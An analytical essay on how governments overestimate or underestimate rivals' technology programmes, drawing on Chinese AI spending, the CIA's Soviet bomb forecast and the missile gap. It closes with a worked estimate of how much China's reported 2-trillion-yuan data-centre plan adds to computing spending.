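Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the US government, used a stricter definition. In *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020) found only $138 million of Chinese civilian spending in 2018 that they could reasonably compare with American federal research spending. They called this a lower bound because it left out projects mainly in related fields, such as robotics, that may have included some AI research. They did not estimate a national total because the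 programmes they could examine in full made up only about a tenth of China's civilian research budget. Estimates of "Chinese AI spending" from these few years therefore differ by a factor of 500, mostly because they measure different things.

Colvin and colleagues also traced one misleading comparison to a $15 billion AI fund announced by the city of Tianjin, which commentators had compared with yearly American research spending. The fund had no annual budget and was not limited to research, and the $15 billion had not been paid out. Shanghai announced a fund of about the same size, which opened in 2019 with a tenth of its target. Allen (2019), in *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, cited two regional pledges of this size when he wrote that Chinese government spending on AI was clearly in the tens of billions of dollars. He gave no time period, so he may have been right about the eventual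 total, but the pledges alone couldn't establish it.

### The first Soviet atomic bomb

Observers have also seriously underestimated rivals' programmes. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the CIA had repeated its forecast that the most probable date was mid-1953. According to Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), the agency's first estimate, in 1946, was 1950 to 1953. After three more years of analysis, the CIA had narrowed that range to a less accurate date.

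CIA analysts expected a uranium shortage to slow the Soviet bomb project, but the shortage turned out not to matter. The Soviet Union seemed to have little high-grade ore, and the CIA assumed that the United States and Britain were limiting its progress by buying up foreign supplies and restricting exports of equipment. The CIA also based its estimate of the Soviet timetable on the American project, although the Soviets had captured German scientists, had spies in the American programme, and knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work.

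One source provided strong evidence that the forecast was wrong. In January 1947 an engineer at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The whole United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. The only use for so much calcium of that purity was making uranium metal, and 30 tons could make up to 60 tons of uranium. Wartime aerial photographs of the plant supported the report. But the analysts rejected the evidence because they believed, from an old estimate of Soviet ore reserves, that the Soviets didn't have enough ore for so large a programme.

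The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the agency's forecast of the first Soviet atomic bomb had been wrong by only a "few months", according to the National Security Archive. That was true only of the earliest date in the forecast, mid-1950, which the CIA had called only "remotely possible" in an estimate reproduced by the Atomic Archive. The date it had thought most probable was almost four years too late.

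The mistake helped lead the CIA to break up the office responsible in late 1950. The harm to the country is harder to establish. President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, and might have done so earlier with a better forecast. The Soviets surprised American officials again by testing a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953, nine months after the first American test, as the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* relates.

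The Soviets had not announced a bomb programme or a budget for one, so an analyst whose only method was to discount announcements would have missed a major weapons programme.

### Chinese chips, AI models and cars

Some Americans made a similar mistake about Chinese AI, this time about advanced chips rather than uranium. In 2023 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC surprised US officials with the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 phones. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who had chaired a US government commission on AI, said in May 2024 that America was two or three years ahead of China. By November he thought China had nearly caught up, and admitted that he had expected the chip restrictions to hold it back. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones, and President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

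The controls made it harder for Chinese companies to buy enough chips. Chinese engineers responded by looking for ways around the shortage, and it was a mistake to assume that it would stop them. Concluding from this that chips don't matter would be overcorrecting.

Observers judged the Chinese electric car industry by its early products. In 2011 Elon Musk laughed when an interviewer suggested that BYD might compete with Tesla. BYD's cars were not very good then, so Musk may have been right about the models on sale, but by 2025 BYD was selling many more battery-electric cars than Tesla. Governments were also slow to notice the industry's progress. The European Union imposed extra duties on Chinese electric cars only in 2024, when they were already gaining customers in Europe. Earlier duties might have protected European carmakers, but they would also have made electric cars more expensive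 for European drivers.

The industry's many failures also attracted more attention than the few companies that were learning to build cars cheaply. Empty data centres could have the same effect on foreign views of Chinese AI.

### Rivals' figures in debates over chips and data centres

In January 2017 President Obama's science advisers warned that China was backing its chip industry with over $100 billion in government-directed funds. The first Big Fund had raised only about $20 billion by then, and much of the rest was probably money that local governments hoped to raise. Supporters of what became the CHIPS Act later often cited figures of up to $150 billion.

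The advisers wanted the United States to innovate faster rather than match China's $150 billion, so the same figure could support different policies. By 2022, Congress also had other reasons to subsidise factories. A chip shortage had stopped American car plants, and most of the world's advanced chips came from Taiwan. Those problems would have remained even if China's $150 billion had turned out to be $50 billion.

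The AI debate has shifted towards comparing electricity. In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51. It called this an "electron gap" and asked for the CHIPS Act's tax credit to cover AI data centres. These figures are better evidence than a fund's target, because they count power plants that exist. But much of the Chinese capacity is solar, which produces less electricity per gigawatt than gas, and data centres use under 2 percent of China's power. OpenAI also stood to gain from the tax credit, much as the Air Force had from the missile gap.

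Two days after the White House event announcing the $500 billion Stargate project, Bank of China announced a trillion-yuan plan for AI companies, which some foreign reports called China's answer to Stargate. A large state bank could hardly have planned five years of lending in two days, so Stargate probably influenced, at most, when the bank made the announcement. It would be more useful to know how much of the $500 billion Chinese officials thought was real, but governments seldom publish such estimates.

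### Causes and convenient arguments

A politician who cites a rival's programme may be responding to it or may just be using it to justify something already planned. Public statements can't settle which, because politicians would say much the same in both cases. Their actions before the announcement and after the facts changed are more informative.

Britain's Alvey Programme passes the first test fairly well. British officials, academics and businesspeople attended the Fifth Generation conference in Japan in October 1981 and explored working with the Japanese before Alvey began. But the government was also worried about the survival of ICL, Britain's main computer company, and might have supported the industry anyway. The American programme is a weaker case, because the Defense Department had its own military reasons to want better computers.

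The missile gap fails the second test. It helped Kennedy win votes and money, but Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no gap, and the September estimate confirmed this. If fear of Soviet ICBMs had been driving the American build-up, the build-up should then have slowed. Instead the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. A crisis over Berlin in the summer of 1961 explains some of the extra spending, and both the Air Force and its suppliers wanted the missiles.

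The $70 billion claim is harder to connect to any decision. The Pentagon's planned AI research budget rose from about $1.4 billion in fiscal 2019 to $4 billion in fiscal 2020, after Jamieson's speech. But the Pentagon had already started its best-known AI project, Maven, in 2017. Internal budget papers from before and after the speech could show whether officials changed their plans because of it. Without those papers, the evidence supports at most the conclusion that the number made a larger budget easier to defend.

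Correcting an inflated estimate should shrink a programme that the estimate caused, but if the programme had other supporters, they will look for another argument for it.

### How often observers are wrong

These cases show how mistakes happen, but not how often. Historians study the missile gap because the estimates were badly wrong, and write less about the years when analysts counted correctly. Concluding from these cases that governments are nearly always wrong about their rivals would be no more reliable than judging Chinese chip factories by the two most famous failures.

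The balance between overestimates and underestimates is no more reliable. An inflated estimate may leave speeches and budget requests that are easy to find, but an underestimate often leaves no record because nobody thought the rival's programme worth a report. Steury found that none of the roughly 80 estimates the CIA office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb.

A fair error rate would require a complete set of forecasts, including the unremarkable ones. In 1979 American officials reviewed a decade of estimates of Soviet nuclear forces and found that they were generally right about when missiles with several warheads would enter service. The estimates were too high on how much the Soviets would upgrade their military infrastructure, and too low on how quickly Soviet missiles would become more accurate. A government could keep the same kind of record for AI by writing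 down how much money it expects to arrive, and by when, each time a rival announces a fund.

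## A worked example: discounting China's two-trillion-yuan data-centre plan

In June 2026, Bloomberg News' *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reported that China was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of data centres. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that the planning ministry, the NDRC, was drafting the plan with other agencies. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the centres, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the technology, including AI chips. Most of the money would come from central government debt and state investment funds, and the rest from bank loans and private capital. The sources said discussions were at an early stage and details could change.

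The plan averages 400 billion yuan a year. A reasonable central estimate is that it will cause about 80 billion in extra spending, though the evidence is consistent with anything from zero to 320 billion.

### What Beijing has adopted since June

By early December Beijing had adopted the network as a goal, but no public document committed the 2 trillion yuan. The Politburo had listed computing among six national infrastructure networks in April. In October a Party commission issued a national plan that called for faster construction, according to 每日经济新闻's *《国家信息化“十五五”规划》印发* (2026). In November three ministries ordered a national platform for monitoring and allocating computing power (Yicai's *三部门：优化算力资源供给* (2026)). Neither press account gives a sum for computing.

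An official did give a sum on 31 July, twice as large. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) reports that an NDRC spokesman, Jiang Yi, expected 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030. The Chinese wording was more cautious. *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (刘, 2026) reports that Jiang spoke of "planned investment" of about 5 trillion yuan each for the power grid and underground pipes, but for computing cited only an estimate by "relevant institutions".

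That caution had disappeared by November. 网易's *10万亿级大棋局* (2026), a Shanghai Securities News article, attributes the 4 trillion to the NDRC itself and describes a 10-trillion-yuan investment cycle. It supports the larger number with an estimate that the network will generate 12 to 16 trillion yuan of output across its supply chain, which is not a measure of investment.

Some public money has started to reach companies. In September the government launched a financing tool that supplements the capital companies put into projects. 央视's *算力中心“冬抢”工期 融资难题怎么破？* (2026), a state television report, says Chindata, a private data-centre operator, obtained 113 million yuan this way for a site in Huailai, near Beijing. A Chindata manager put the basic construction cost of one 50-megawatt building at 500 million yuan, so the money would cover less than a quarter of it.

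Bank of China also promised at least 300 billion yuan of financial support for the computing industry by 2030, in a programme with the three state telecoms operators and an insurer. Some of this may be part of the trillion yuan it had promised AI companies in January 2025.

The central government debt in Bloomberg's account is harder to find. In July, a broker still only expected special treasury bonds to favour computing (中财网, *算力网成“六张网”核心 7万亿投资蓄势待发*, 2026). Another broker found that by August local governments had put much more of their own special bonds into data centres, cloud computing and AI (中财网, *算力网景气度领跑六张网*, 2026). This borrowing is real, but it is local rather than central government debt.

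### Is the sum new?

Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had given the same number 18 months earlier. In January 2025, Shen Zhulin, deputy head of the National Data Administration, told a press conference that data infrastructure would attract about 400 billion yuan of direct investment a year, or about 2 trillion over five years (Fan, *National data infra design underway*, 2025).

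The two sums may not cover the same things. Shen was presenting guidelines that aim to make most of China's public, corporate and personal data searchable in a single catalogue by 2029. According to CSET's *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure*, this requires a system of data identifiers, identity checks and a secure network. Computing facilities were only one part. Shen also described investment that the policy would attract, whereas Bloomberg's sources described money that would come mostly from the state.

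Trivium is therefore right that the number is old, but the state funding and the 80 percent rule would be new. If the two sums describe the same money, the five years began in 2025, and nearly 800 billion yuan should already have been invested.

The yearly figure appeared even earlier, in 2022, when the news site 环球网 reported that the Eastern Data, Western Computing programme would draw in more than 400 billion yuan a year. Sixth Tone's 400 billion for the entire programme may be the same figure with "a year" left out. China Daily's *China plans major hike in big data investment* (2022) cites an NDRC official who expected more than 3 trillion yuan of investment in data centres and related fields between 2021 and 2025.

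| Date | What the sum covers | Yuan | Kind of sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Eastern Data, Western Computing | over 400 billion a year | Investment to be drawn in |
| May 2022 | Data centres and related fields, 2021–25 | over 3 trillion | Expected investment |
| January 2025 | Data infrastructure, five years | about 2 trillion | Investment to be attracted |
| June 2026 | National data-centre network, five years | about 2 trillion | Mostly state money, unconfirmed |
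| July 2026 | Computing network, 2026–30 | 4 trillion | Estimated investment, mostly by enterprises |

Treating each row as a new programme would give a total of more than 11 trillion yuan, even excluding the first row. The programmes differ too much in scope to correct the total precisely, but the last three probably overlap heavily.

### Who would pay?

Bloomberg's sources said most of the money would come from the state, while Jiang said most would come from enterprises. Both could be right. Bloomberg's 2 trillion yuan excludes spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which Jiang's 4 trillion presumably includes. State-owned China Mobile is also an enterprise, so its data centres count as enterprise investment even if a state bank lends it the money.

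Local evidence fits Jiang's account better. Huailai has signed up 33 computing companies with planned investment of over 200 billion yuan, more than 80 percent of it private. But Huailai is close to Beijing's technology companies, and a remote western site might depend much more on state operators.

Spending could also reach 4 trillion without any new state programme. Rhodium Group's forecasts for Chinese companies' AI spending in 2026 and 2027 already add up to about 2.2 trillion. Reaching 4 trillion by 2030 would therefore be poor evidence that Beijing had carried out the plan Bloomberg described.

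Spending on the power grid could also be counted twice. Bloomberg's sources said that including the grid could raise the plan to at least 5 trillion yuan, but in May the NDRC had already announced more than 5 trillion yuan for the grid alone (Xu 2026, *NDRC*).

### What the telecoms operators already planned

The three state telecoms operators are the natural candidates to build the plan's data centres, and they were increasing their computing budgets before Bloomberg's report. China Mobile spent 15.6 billion yuan on its computing network in the first half of 2026, 71 percent more than a year earlier, according to 央视's *利好！40000亿元！投资机会来了* (2026). China Unicom (2026) reported capital expenditure of 24.1 billion yuan, including about 8.9 billion yuan (37 percent) for computing.

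China Telecom's share is partly a guess. Yicai Global's *China's Big Three Telcos Shift Spending Focus to Computing Power* reports that the company spent about a quarter of its 80.4 billion yuan of capital expenditure on computing in 2025. Its computing investment nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, which suggests it spent 10 to 20 billion yuan in that half-year. Together, the three operators were spending on computing at a rate of roughly 80 billion yuan a year.

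In November China Mobile announced that it would invest more than 100 billion yuan in computing in 2027. If the other two just keep up their 2026 pace, the total will be about 150 billion. It isn't clear how much of the increase is due to the plan. China Mobile may be spending the first of the plan's money, or it may be responding to customers, as Alibaba and Tencent are.

Some of this money is also moving between budgets. Caixin's *China Telecom to Boost AI Spending Amid Capex Cut and Slowing Growth* (2026) reports that the company planned to cut its total capital expenditure by 9.2 percent in 2026 while sharply raising its AI spending. A rival should include the money China Telecom moved when counting AI chips, but should not treat it as an increase when estimating the state's total effort.

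### Are there enough Chinese chips?

If 60 percent of the annual 400 billion yuan goes on AI servers, and Chinese suppliers provide 80 percent of those, they would have to deliver 192 billion yuan of servers a year. At an assumed 150,000 yuan per chip, including its share of the server, that is about 1.3 million chips. China's first all-domestic cluster of 100,000 chips opened in July, and the plan would need the equivalent of 13 more every year.

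China is installing AI computing capacity quickly. The industry ministry's count rose 19 percent between June and September, from 2,185 to 2,592 exaflops. But the total includes foreign chips, so it doesn't show what Chinese factories can produce.

The 1.3 million chips would be almost a third of the 4.2 million that 赛格大道 gives as existing demand for Chinese-made AI chips. If factories can't expand fast enough, China Mobile will get chips that Alibaba would otherwise have bought, and national spending will rise by less than the state pays. Private companies could make up part of the shortfall by buying Nvidia's H200, if the US and Chinese governments keep allowing the sales.

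### Three estimates of the extra spending

The estimates below are of how much the plan adds to yearly spending on computing across China. The calculation takes the part of the 400 billion yuan meant for data centres, multiplies it by the share that is actually spent, and subtracts what the operators would have spent anyway. It then removes the part that only displaces spending by private buyers.

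| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan's yearly sum, billion yuan | 400 | 400 | 400 | Bloomberg's total, spread evenly |
| Share for data centres, not cables or data systems | 60% | 80% | 100% | Judgement |
| Share of the money that arrives on time | 40% | 70% | 100% | Judgement, informed by earlier funds |
| Operators' yearly spending without the plan, billion yuan | 150 | 115 | 80 | Company figures, partly estimated |
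| Share of the rest that doesn't displace private buyers | 50% | 75% | 100% | Judgement |
| **Extra spending, billion yuan a year** | **0** | **82** | **320** | |

In the middle case, 80 percent of 400 billion yuan is 320 billion, of which 224 billion arrives. Subtracting the 115 billion the operators would have spent anyway leaves 109 billion, and three-quarters of that is 82 billion. In the low case, only 96 billion arrives, less than they would have spent without the plan, so the plan adds nothing.

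The middle estimate for the share of the money that arrives is a little above 62 percent, the share of their targets that guidance funds had in commitments at the end of 2024. It is higher because the telecoms operators have steady revenue and take orders from Beijing, which makes them more reliable than a county fund's investors. It is only a little higher because the plan had no confirmed budget in June, and Big Fund I, which raised more than its target, is a single case.

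The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Assumption changed | Result at low value, billion yuan | Result at high value, billion yuan | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the money that arrives | 10 | 154 | 144 |
| Share for data centres | 40 | 124 | 84 |
| Displacement of private buyers | 55 | 109 | 54 |
| Operators' spending without the plan | 56 | 108 | 52 |

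The estimate depends most on the share of the money that arrives, which is also the assumption with the least direct evidence. More research into the operators' accounts would narrow the range only slightly. The low and high estimates are better read as outer limits than as likely outcomes, because each requires every assumption to err in the same direction.

Splitting the total evenly across the years is also a simplification. Beijing is still drafting the detailed plans, so spending would probably start low and peak towards 2030.

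### Comparison with current spending

The plan's middle estimate is about $12 billion a year, and its high estimate is about $47 billion. According to Caixin, the credit rating agency Moody's forecasts that leading Chinese technology companies will have capital expenditure of $140 billion to $165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027. The six largest American cloud companies will spend over $785 billion in 2026. The plan's middle estimate is 1.5 percent of that, and its high estimate is 6 percent.

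Even the undiscounted 400 billion yuan would be about 7.5 percent of American spending. Trivium makes the same comparison and calls the headline number "peanuts". Building is cheaper in China, but even if a dollar bought twice as much capacity there, the middle estimate would be equivalent to only 3 percent of American spending.

The plan matters more within China. The middle estimate would add about 9 percent to the 932 billion yuan that Rhodium Group expects Chinese companies to spend this year, and the high estimate would add a third.

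### Observations that should change the estimate

The table ranks five kinds of evidence by how directly they would show that new state money is paying for the network.

| Observation | Known by early December 2026 | How the middle estimate should change |
|---|---|---|
| Central bonds issued for computing | None known | Towards 154 billion yuan if large enough to fund the plan |
| A line for the network in the central budget | None known | Towards about 120 billion |
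| Tenders won by suppliers | One award of 2.63 billion from China Mobile | Up only if operators' yearly awards pass about 150 billion |
| Deliveries of Chinese chips | A 100,000-chip cluster, begun too early to be a result of the plan | Towards 109 billion if private buyers also get all they want |
| Power connections | Many new sites, often private | Little, unless a state operator owns the site |

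A rival that wants to know how much computing power China has would rank the evidence in nearly the reverse order. A site that draws 500 megawatts is better evidence of working machines than any bond. But private companies are building many such sites, so a new grid connection doesn't show that the plan paid for the site.

Bonds rank first as evidence because Bloomberg's sources named central debt as the main source of money, and because governments can't easily hide a large bond issue. A budget line is slightly weaker evidence because the finance ministry can delay or redirect the spending. Both are public, so their absence would also be informative. If the budget and the bond programme for 2027 both leave out computing, the share of money expected to arrive should fall to about 40 percent and the middle estimate to 10 billion yuan. Beijing could still tell state banks to lend to the operators,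 which would show up as rising debt in the operators' accounts.

China Mobile's tender for "supernodes", groups of AI chips that work as a single machine, is the best evidence so far on chips. It was the company's largest supernode purchase, and all five bidders offered Chinese technology. The surveillance company Dahua announced on 2 November that one of its subsidiaries had won 2.63 billion yuan of the work. That is less than 1 percent of the plan's yearly sum, although other bidders may have won other parts.

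### Coordination and chip demand

The total may be the wrong thing to discount if the plan mainly connects existing data centres and guarantees orders for Chinese chipmakers. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Bloomberg that a unified network would pool scattered regional resources and give more companies access to powerful computing.

If better coordination raised the use of China's AI chips from 30 to 40 percent, they would do a third more work, a gain in capacity that would otherwise take China about six months to add at its summer 2026 pace. State television reports that use rose even more on a network linking more than 30 computing centres, from under 50 percent to full load (央视's *又一万亿级投资周期开启！* (2026)). But it doesn't define "use", and the claim is hard to reconcile with reports of idle local centres.

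Coordination helps much less at centres whose chips don't run customers' software. China Telecom is working on this problem, and its scheduling platform now supports more than 20 types of chip, according to its *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026). But supporting a chip in a scheduling system is easier than training one large model across several types of chip.

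The argument about chip demand is stronger, because the 80 percent rule would apply to all the money that arrives, including money the operators would have spent anyway. In the middle case, 224 billion yuan arrives each year. If 60 percent of that goes on AI servers, the rule would guarantee Chinese suppliers about 108 billion yuan in yearly orders, which is more than all the spending the plan adds. Steady orders would make it easier for Huawei and its competitors to finance new production and improve their software.

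The 80 percent rule would change less if the operators already buy mostly Chinese equipment, as China Mobile's tender suggests. It also can't raise output quickly while factories are short of advanced machines. Still, foreign companies that sell AI chips could lose Chinese customers even if the plan brings no new money, so their governments should respond to the rule before they respond to the 2 trillion yuan.
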